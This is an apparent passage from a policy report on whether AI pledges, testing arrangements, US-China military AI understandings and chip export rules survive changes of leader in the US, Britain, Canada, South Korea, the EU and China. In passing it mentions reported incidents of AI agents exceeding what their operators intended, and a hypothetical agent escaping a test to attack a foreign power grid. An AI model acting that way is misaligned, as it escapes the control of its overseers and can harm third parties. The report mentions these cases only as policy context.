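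| Network of safety institutes | Nov 2024 | Political statement | Government testing bodies | Renamed | Partly |
| AI infrastructure order | Jan 2025 | Executive order | Data-centre companies | Rewritten | Federal land, without the clean-power condition |
| Cybersecurity order | Jan 2025 | Executive order | Federal agencies | Rewritten | Partly |

The two handovers differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause. AI was hardly an election issue in 2020, and Trump's early orders mostly promoted research and government use, which both parties supported. Biden's order put a duty on private companies, and the 2024 Republican platform proposed replacing the order with AI development based on free speech and "Human Flourishing", according to the National Law Review. The different outcomes could reflect the growing partisanship of AI policy, the content of the orders, the two presidents'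 habits, or all of these.

The sixteen rows also provide much less evidence than sixteen independent cases would, because a few people in the same White House settled most of the 2025 outcomes within months of each other, following the same policy. No American president has yet inherited a binding promise to limit AI development, so neither handover tested the kind of commitment that the most ambitious proposals need.

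### Frontier testing returns in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up an arrangement for the government to examine the most capable models before their developers share them more widely. Unlike Biden's reporting requirement, the arrangement is voluntary. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treats the order as a sharp change of course for the administration.

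| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Those whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in classified tests |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and the company's own tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
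| Main dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation of events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Who decides which models count | Commerce Department | NSA director |

The new order is weaker because companies can refuse to take part, and it rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing system. But a company that does take part gives the government the model itself, whereas Biden's order required only information about it.

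The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That is true only of presidential orders, because CAISI had kept working with companies. The administration's July 2025 plan, available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), had also recommended evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

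The change of president explains the loss of compulsory reporting much better than it explains the return of testing. Biden's reporting requirement ended within hours of the handover, too quickly for new evidence about AI to be the reason, and Trump's party had promised months earlier to repeal the order behind it. Testing returned in June 2026, while Trump was still president. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the June order followed increased attention to what frontier models could do in cyberattacks.

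The effect of new events is not fully separate from the effect of a change of president, because the response to those events may depend on who is president. A Democratic president facing the same evidence might have made testing compulsory or included biological weapons. Trump's advisers had also changed. David Sacks, his AI adviser when the administration dismantled Biden's policies, had left that post by June 2026.

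Sacks still seems to have had some influence. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but cancelled the event, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives. According to PBS, Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed the scaled-back version twelve days later. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to drug regulation, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final order rejected compulsory approval.

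The scope of American AI policy changed in those weeks without any election, and foreign governments would have struggled to find out what the new policy was. The administration completed the testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Other governments could read that American companies might submit their models for testing, but not on what terms.

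## US and Chinese AI promises and chip export rules

Most of the AI policies that Trump inherited in 2025 applied to American agencies and companies. The most ambitious proposals for AI agreements depend on promises between the United States and China, but the two governments have made very few. Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping made one in November 2024, and Trump and Xi made more in 2026. American rules on exporting AI chips have changed repeatedly, often under the same president.

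### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the US election. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence appears in a paragraph about AI, though it does not mention AI itself. The leaders also stressed that both countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently.

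This wording requires little. It affirms a need for human control without promising to maintain it, and the readout does not define human control. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision. The statement also does not provide for inspections.

The statement is also not legally binding. The White House issued it as a summary of a meeting, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

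Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the modest scope of the US-Chinese statement on AI and nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he described it as the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle to build on. He did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area.

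When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he replied, "No, obviously not." He said the new administration would make its own decisions, but he expected it to continue much of the work on China and alliances.

Xi agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear weapons when Biden had 65 days left in office. This is slight evidence against the idea that rivals withhold cooperation when they expect a new government. But if China had no plans to let AI launch its missiles, it had to change almost nothing to comply, and it would have lost little if Trump had abandoned the statement.

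Trump's administration does not appear to have publicly reaffirmed or renounced the 2024 statement. In a 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, and the defence act that became law five weeks after the Lima meeting made a similar principle US policy. Humans still control American nuclear weapons, but these other commitments make that poor evidence that the statement itself made a difference.

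### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue".

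Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). He uses it for AI in general, not only for systems that far exceed human ability. The White House said Xi had agreed to use the term too, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to "AI". The difference is about vocabulary, but it shows how easily accounts of an agreement can diverge without a joint text.

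*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system could cover an AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks a foreign power grid, but it might not cover one that steals data from a single company. The government whose company caused the incident would have reason to interpret "threaten national security" narrowly.

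The 2026 AI dialogue between the US and China partly revived talks from Biden's presidency. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials from both sides met in Geneva in May 2024. But when the White House announced the 2026 dialogue, it said the two countries had "established" it and did not mention the earlier talks.

The incident channel could stop working without any change of leader. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi were both in office throughout, and the two countries resumed high-level military talks only after the two leaders met in November 2023. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*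 (2026).

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes three versions of it from the same interview:

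- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first version is much broader than the others. Some warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. If AI controlled such a gun, firing it without human approval would break a rule about "any" military decision, but probably not a rule about major operations. The third version applies only to the launch, so a commander could approve an attack and then let AI choose the targets.

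China's official account is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not report an agreement on this or mention military AI, but it does report a joint decision to draw up an action plan for more stable relations.

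Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described without wanting to publicise it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a firm agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. A future president who wanted to abandon it could say the United States never formally agreed to anything.

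Trump also rejected wider rules on AI at the summit. He told the other leaders that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which is based on notes by reporters travelling with the president, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the same speech, describes him as opposing "globalist" regulation instead.

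The difference matters because opposition to robust regulation would cover any strict rules, while opposition to globalist regulation would leave room for a deal between two countries. The second version fits what Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in September, when he supported talks with China but warned against letting them become global governance. Either way, Trump's speech gives little reason to expect him to turn the understanding into a treaty that other countries could join.

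### Whether the 2024 promise survived

| | November 2024 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Use of nuclear weapons | AI risks, benefits and incidents | Military decisions that use AI |
| Substance | Humans keep control | Regular talks and a communication channel | Humans stay involved |
| American account | Official readout | Official fact sheet | Bessent's interview |
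| Chinese account | Official summary with a similar point | Official statement in nearly the same words | Xi's general remarks on human control |
| Time left in the US president's term | 65 days | Almost 28 months | 26 months |

If Bessent described the November understanding accurately, it is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers major military actions with conventional weapons as well as nuclear strikes. But it may be weaker, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

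The understanding looks like a new promise that resembles the 2024 one, rather than a continuation of it. Bessent presented it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, and nothing in his reported remarks connects it to Biden. There is also no sign that Trump's administration changed or kept any nuclear policy because of the Lima statement.

The distinction affects how much a rival can expect from the next president. If Trump had kept Biden's promise because it was an American promise, China would have some reason to think that Trump's successor would keep Trump's. A new promise shows only that two presidents from opposing parties each wanted something similar. That is still encouraging, since a shared interest may outlast a particular text. But neither country gives up much by keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so the case provides little evidence about whether a new president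 would renew a promise to pause AI training.

In June 2026, Trump ordered a new version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, which may soon provide better evidence. If it is stricter about human involvement than the old one, the understanding may have influenced American policy. If it is looser, China could reasonably doubt that the understanding meant much even to the president who made it.

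### How the chip rules changed

Export rules determine which American chips other countries can expect to buy. Biden's Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed slower versions that stayed within the limits. In October 2023, Commerce tightened the limits to cover those too, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules.

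In January 2025, days before Biden left office, Commerce issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. It sorted countries into three groups:

- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries faced caps. The basic cap for each country equalled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027.
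- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. One of its objections was that Biden had given dozens of friendly countries second-tier status.

The rules for China changed more often. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip there, which stopped sales and led the company to take a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the change to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

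At the end of September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on the list. Trump and Xi met in South Korea a month later, and their trade deal suspended the new rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a 25 per cent share for the government. By the measure in the export rules, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and more than three times the limit the Biden administration set in 2023. The next month the Commerce Department began considering H200 licence applications case by case.

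On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again. According to AsiaOne, the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

### New presidents and changed minds

| Date | Decision | Effect | Policy it changed |
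|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter for China | Biden's |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of the diffusion rule | Looser for most countries | Biden's |
| July 2025 | Return of the H20 | Looser for China | Trump's |
| Sept 2025 | Wider export blacklist | Tighter for Chinese companies | One that both had followed |
| Nov 2025 | Suspension of the wider blacklist | Looser for Chinese companies | Trump's |
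| Dec 2025 | Permission for the H200 | Looser for China | Biden's, which Trump had kept |
| Nov 2026 | Curbs on chips and overseas data centres | Tighter for China | Trump's |

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule is the clearest reversal by a new president. The administration withdrew the rule within four months of taking office and attacked it as Biden's. No major change in AI seems to explain the decision.

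The other two departures from Biden's policies are harder to attribute to the election. A Democratic president might also have restricted the H20 in April, because Biden had already tightened the limits once to stop sales of chips designed to comply with them. Dropping the H200 ban went against the direction of Biden's policy, so a Democratic president would have been less likely to do it. But Trump kept the ban for more than ten months first, which suggests that he changed his mind or found something to trade it for.

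Three of the decisions changed policies that Trump himself had set. The H20 restriction lasted about three months and the wider blacklist six weeks, both shorter than the diffusion rule's four months. These changes are type shifts in Patell and Guest's sense only if Trump's aims changed. If he wanted to use chips as a bargaining tool all along, his aims were stable and only the terms changed. A foreign buyer would have trouble telling which had happened, and would lose its supply either way.

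Officials under the same president also disagreed about how to restrict chips. Bessent had spoken publicly of his differences with Lutnick, but after Shenzhen he played them down, saying that everyone was following Trump's instructions. A foreign government therefore has to follow arguments inside an administration as well as election results.

US policy has been steadier in limiting what advanced technology China can buy. In Lima, Sullivan said that Biden's team would urge its successors to keep strict controls on a small range of that technology. Trump has raised the limit but not removed it. The November curbs also serve one aim of the diffusion rule he withdrew, which was to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through other countries.

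The chip rules show how unstable a policy can be when one president controls it and can trade it for something else. The same president could offer to pause AI training in a trade deal and withdraw the offer in the next dispute. However, the rules do not directly test whether the United States would keep a promise of restraint, because export restrictions hold China back, whereas an AI pause would hold back American companies too.

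### What China has said about American promises

When Xi met Biden in Lima, he said China was ready to work with a new administration and would "strive for a smooth transition", DW reported. This is weak evidence of trust, because Xi had good reason to be polite about the next president whatever he thought of him.

China's complaints have been more specific. In May 2025, one day after the two countries announced a tariff truce, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's advanced chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of undermining the truce and cited the warning as an example. In October, the ministry objected that the United States had widened its export blacklist only weeks after talks in Madrid.

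Both complaints are about what Trump's administration did soon after its own negotiations, not about a successor breaking an earlier president's promises. They also had an obvious bargaining purpose. China made the October complaint while defending its new controls on rare earths, and accusing the United States of breaking faith first made those controls look like a response. Chinese officials may well have believed the complaints, but they had reason to make them either way.

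After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy between Trump and Xi was important. He thought the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The remark implies that he would not want relations to depend on the two leaders alone. This is one analyst's opinion, however, and China benefits when foreign readers see it as the side that wants stable arrangements.

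Each side has also treated calls for restraint as a trick. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called fears of AI catastrophe a conspiracy to help China win the AI race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from the American company Anthropic as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both sides softened their language before the summit. If Chinese officials really see American calls for caution as a tactic, even a promise that bound future presidents would not be enough to persuade them.

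China's treatment of American chips may be better evidence of its beliefs than its official statements are. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it, even though those companies needed computing power. Officials may not have wanted to depend on a supply that Washington could cut off again, or they may have been holding out for better chips.

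Orders for the H200 help to distinguish these explanations. If China had only wanted a better chip, it should have placed large orders once it was allowed to buy one. In November 2026, Bessent reported "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry. This fits a fear of dependence, but China would want its own chip industry even if it trusted the United States completely. Bessent was also defending Trump's chip policy, so he had reason to portray the demand as small.

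Other analysts put less emphasis on American unreliability. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. That would make a demanding agreement difficult even if neither country changed its leader. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip curbs and shifting politics in Washington as threats to improving relations.

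### What US allies have said

The diffusion rule divided the European Union by giving ten member states nearly free access to chips and placing caps on the other seventeen, including Poland. When Biden's administration announced the rule in January 2025, two members of the European Commission said they were concerned and looked forward to working with the next administration. They had a clear interest in getting the caps removed, so their statement was lobbying as much as a judgement of American reliability. It also shows that allies can welcome a change of president, as can rivals that dislike the present government.

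In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued more broadly that the old international order had broken down. He said Canada was working on AI with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. Canada was among the eighteen favoured partners under the diffusion rule, so access to chips was not its main grievance. Carney was responding largely to Trump's tariffs and threats, and was also trying to win partners for his own policy. But the speech put Canada's relations with its largest customer at some risk, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said.

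Allies' purchases are as hard to interpret as their speeches. In August 2025 the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It might have made this pledge even if it expected the United States to cut off supplies, because no other supplier could offer chips as good as Nvidia's best in that quantity. The pledge was also part of a trade deal that the EU made under threat of higher tariffs.

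## AI pledges under new governments elsewhere, and in China under one leader

If AI pledges fail because governments change, most failures should follow a handover, especially to a rival party, and pledges should mostly hold while the same leader stays. The American record is a poor test of this because it covers only two handovers, and the chip rules changed repeatedly under one president. Britain, Canada, South Korea and the European Union have also made AI pledges, and China has made its pledges under one leader, who took power in 2012.

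### Britain's AI institute under three prime ministers

Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Keir Starmer replaced him after Labour won the July 2024 election. An analyst told GZERO Media that Britain would probably keep building on Sunak's work, but "dialed down a peg or two".

Starmer's government kept the UK's AI Safety Institute and its testing. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Trump administration renamed the US institute and narrowed its mission four months later, so a change of party had similar effects in both countries.

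Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 without a general election. He was the seventh prime minister since 2016 (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Burnham removed Starmer's allies from the government (ABC News, *UK leader Burnham gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*, 2026), a change that researchers who code support coalitions by party would not record. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that he also cancelled Starmer's digital identity scheme and abolished the department for science and technology, which had housed the institute. One consultant who works with the government expected to get nothing done before September or October.

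The institute fared well in this transition. It moved to the Cabinet Office, closer to the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026), and by 12 October it was evaluating the latest models (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

The most likely reason is that the institute is useful to ministers and imposes little on anyone else. It employs more than a hundred technical experts and gives Britain influence over AI that the country would otherwise lack. But it cannot force a company to hand over a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of parliament, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

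### The law that Britain promised

Labour's other AI pledge would have imposed much more. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Thirteen days after the election, the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned bills, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

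People expected a bill by the end of 2024. In March 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) told clients that it would not appear before the summer, if at all, and that the government might be trying to align itself with the Trump administration. Computer Weekly complained in *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) that 20 months had passed without a bill or even a consultation. The King's Speech of May 2026 left out AI legislation, though Starmer, who had made the pledge, had been in office the whole time.

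Burnham's ministers have since taken several positions:

- At the Labour Party conference in late September, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, which a lawyer called an overstatement.
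- On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".
- Later that month the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill. As Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it, the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.
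- By 2 December the government wanted an international agreement before any dedicated AI law, and planned to seek one while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
- On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected both a new AI law and a legal duty to have models independently tested before release.

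If Parliament passes the cybersecurity clause, part of the manifesto pledge could survive under another name.

Reynolds explained that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted alone. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that officials also feared the institute would lose its early access to American systems. The pledge that survived has therefore become an argument against keeping the other one. The parliamentary committee, most of whose members are Labour MPs, draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. It lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British policy.

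The evidence for a law had meanwhile grown stronger. In September, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had reported incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.

A Conservative government might have ended up with much the same policy. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation, describes the Conservatives' 2022 strategy as light-touch oversight by existing regulators. But by 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, there were persistent rumours that the Conservatives were also drafting a law to make companies' voluntary commitments compulsory. Both parties seem to have moved towards binding rules while planning them, then backed away when they had to accept the drawbacks.

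### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and, with it, every bill that had not passed, including this one.

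Mark Carney succeeded him as Liberal leader and prime minister in March, then won an election in April. His government could have reintroduced the act, but Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, did not plan to bring it back in its old form. He said in June 2025 that the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

Trudeau's resignation determined when the bill behind this pledge lapsed, but probably not much more. The bill had already spent more than 20 months in committee, where critics attacked the lack of consultation and the many details it left to later regulations, and an election was due by October 2025 in any case. The decision not to revive it is better evidence that the new leader mattered, although Carney came from the same party and faced a trade dispute with the United States that made growth more urgent.

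In Canada, as in Britain, the testing body outlasted the law. Carney kept the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government had launched in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea had the most turbulent change of leadership of these countries. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later, the assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1. The act promotes the AI industry, requires companies to label some AI-generated content, and places safety duties on developers of very large models and operators of high-impact systems.

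The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June. His government wrote the detailed rules. The act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

Lee had little reason to undo a law that his own party, which held a majority in the Assembly, had voted for. The act also gave him money and institutions for an industry he wanted to expand, and it costs companies little, since the highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A pledge that both parties wanted survived an impeachment and a change in the president's party within about a year, but this case doesn't show whether a strict limit on AI development would have survived too.

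### The EU's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to apply in August 2026. Companies asked for more time. In July 2025 a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November.

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to the delay in spring 2026. The main high-risk duties now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, started on time in August 2025.

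Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since 2019, so the same president proposed the act and its postponement. Her Commission also withdrew the AI liability directive it had proposed in 2022. The most likely reasons for these changes are delays to the technical standards companies needed to comply, and growing worry that Europe was falling behind in AI. American criticism of European technology rules added to the pressure.

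In the EU, the 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right, several member states changed governments, and a new commissioner took over technology policy. But these changes were much smaller than Trump replacing Biden, and the Commission reversed itself in under five months with the same people in charge.

### The case for trusting a leader who stays

China looks like an exception to the argument that leadership turnover weakens AI commitments. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 the legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit. Whoever signs an AI agreement with him can expect to deal with him for years, and no opposition party is in a position to take power and cancel his promises.

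He also has more reason to worry about retaliation. A president with four years left can leave most of a long punishment to successors, but a leader who expects ten more years in power would bear much more of it.

This argument holds only if the leader's aims stay fixed, and few people in China can stop Xi if he changes his mind. At the party congress in October 2022 he defended the country's strict COVID-19 controls. After protests in November, the government dropped most of them in early December without needing a legislative vote or facing a court. Xi has also departed from an assurance to a foreign government. Standing beside Barack Obama in 2015, he said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, but China later put missiles there and called them defensive.

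Outsiders also have trouble checking whether China is keeping a promise. When an American president changes AI policy, the change usually becomes public through a published order, a lawsuit, a hearing or a leak. A confidential instruction to Chinese laboratories might not become public for years. Chinese pledges may look steadier than they are because foreigners miss some reversals.

Finally, a leader's long tenure delays a handover but does not prevent it. Xi has no designated successor and would turn 87 in 2040, when the proposed Plan A would restart AI development. A deal lasting that long would probably have to survive a change of leader in Beijing as well as in Washington, and the timing of the change in Beijing cannot be known in advance. Autocracies also have a worse record than democracies of keeping alliances when a new coalition takes over.

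Some invented numbers show how these risks could offset one another over the plan's eleven years.

| Promise | Yearly risk that a sitting leader drops it | Handovers | Chance of surviving 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Xi stays throughout | 5% | None | 57% |
| Chinese, with a possible succession | 5% | An even chance of one, with a 30% risk | 48% |
| American, with strong domestic checks | 1% | Two, each with a 25% risk | 50% |

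If checks on the American president were weaker and the yearly risk were also 5 per cent, the American figure would fall to 32 per cent. Long tenure is an advantage when neither country's leader faces much resistance at home.

### What became of two Chinese pledges

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It promised a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025. China largely met this goal, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. The rules help the Communist Party control information, so it had good reason to keep this promise whatever foreigners thought.

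The State Council, China's cabinet, retreated from a more specific promise. In 2023 and 2024 it listed a comprehensive AI law among the drafts it was preparing for the legislature, but its 2025 plan replaced the draft with a general aim of working on legislation for AI's "healthy development". In October 2025 the legislature added a short article on AI to the cybersecurity law. In Britain, too, a promised AI law gave way to a proposed clause in a cybersecurity bill. Chinese officials have not fully explained the change, but concern about slowing the industry is a plausible reason in both countries.

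China has also changed its position on military AI. In February 2023, it joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague. It declined to endorse the follow-up documents in Seoul in September 2024 and in Spain in February 2026. The United States endorsed the first two documents under Biden and refused the third under Trump, so China stopped endorsing them first, and did so without a change of leader. The texts differed and none was binding, so China did not break a promise by refusing the later ones. Still, a partner who had counted on Xi's long tenure to keep China in the process would have been disappointed.

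### Pledges with and without a handover

| Pledge | Later change of leader | Outcome | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI institute, 2023 | New party in 2024, same party in 2026 | Renamed, testing continues | Useful to ministers and voluntary for companies |
| British AI law, 2024 | Same party in 2026 | Lapsed before the handover | Fear of losing access to American models |
| Canadian AI act, 2022 | Same party in 2025 | Lapsed | Slow progress, then a focus on growth |
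| South Korean AI act, 2024 | New party in 2025 | Kept, with fines postponed | Support from both parties |
| EU high-risk duties, 2024 | None at the head of the Commission | Postponed | Late standards and worry about competitiveness |
| Chinese AI rules by 2025 | None | Largely kept | Useful for controlling information |
| Chinese AI law, 2023 | None | Reduced to a general aim | Probably concern about slowing the industry |
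| Chinese support for military AI statements, 2023 | None | Ended in 2024 | Unclear |

Only two of these eight pledges passed to a rival party, and both survived. Of the other six, only one survived. If a change of party were the main danger, the pledges that passed to a rival party should have fared worse than the others.

Eight hand-picked cases cannot show that elections are harmless to AI pledges. The two pledges that passed to a rival party were also easy to keep, while four of the five that weakened without such a handover would have put substantial duties on companies. The table has no case of an opposing party inheriting a demanding pledge. That happened in the United States in January 2025, when Trump ended the reporting duty for AI developers on his first day. Britain's promised law faded over two years under the party that had promised it. A hostile successor may therefore quickly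 and publicly end a pledge that would have been in trouble anyway.

Elections abroad further complicate the comparison, because Trump's return may have weakened AI pledges in countries where the governing party had not changed. In his first year back in office, Britain postponed its bill, Canada chose not to revive its act, and the Commission proposed its delay. Britain's reported reasons included a wish to stay close to his administration. A government judging an ally's promise has to consider both the ally's elections and those of any country the ally depends on for AI.

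## Ways to make an AI commitment outlast its makers

Most AI pledges that survived a change of government did so because the new leaders found them useful. A government that wants a less convenient promise to last has to give its successors reasons to keep it, make it hard for them to leave, or ensure that they would lose something by leaving. It can also design the agreement so that less depends on its successors. The table lists the main methods and the parts of the argument from turnover that each one addresses.

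| Device | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Support from both parties, and groups that depend on the policy | A new government may want to leave |
| Legislation, independent bodies, and locks on weapons or chips | It can leave |
| Automatic penalties and escrow | Leaving costs it little |
| Short terms with renewal after each election | The deal pays only if it outlasts a handover |
| Notice periods | Rivals who fear a sudden exit refuse to cooperate |

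### Support from both parties and from Congress

If opposition leaders endorse an AI agreement before the government signs it, they will find it harder to campaign against it and may be less inclined to leave it if they later win power. Involving the legislature early helps secure that support, because members can change terms they would otherwise attack later. Early involvement also makes it possible to pass a statute, which a new president cannot revoke alone.

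Research on American laws only partly supports this. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer, 2013), a study of why reforms fail to take root, cites evidence that later Congresses are more likely to amend laws that passed against strong opposition. But it also cites a finding that laws kept their original form longer if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when they passed, the opposite of what Thrower found for executive orders. A bill that needs votes from both parties often combines conflicting aims, which may give a later Congress reason to rewrite it.

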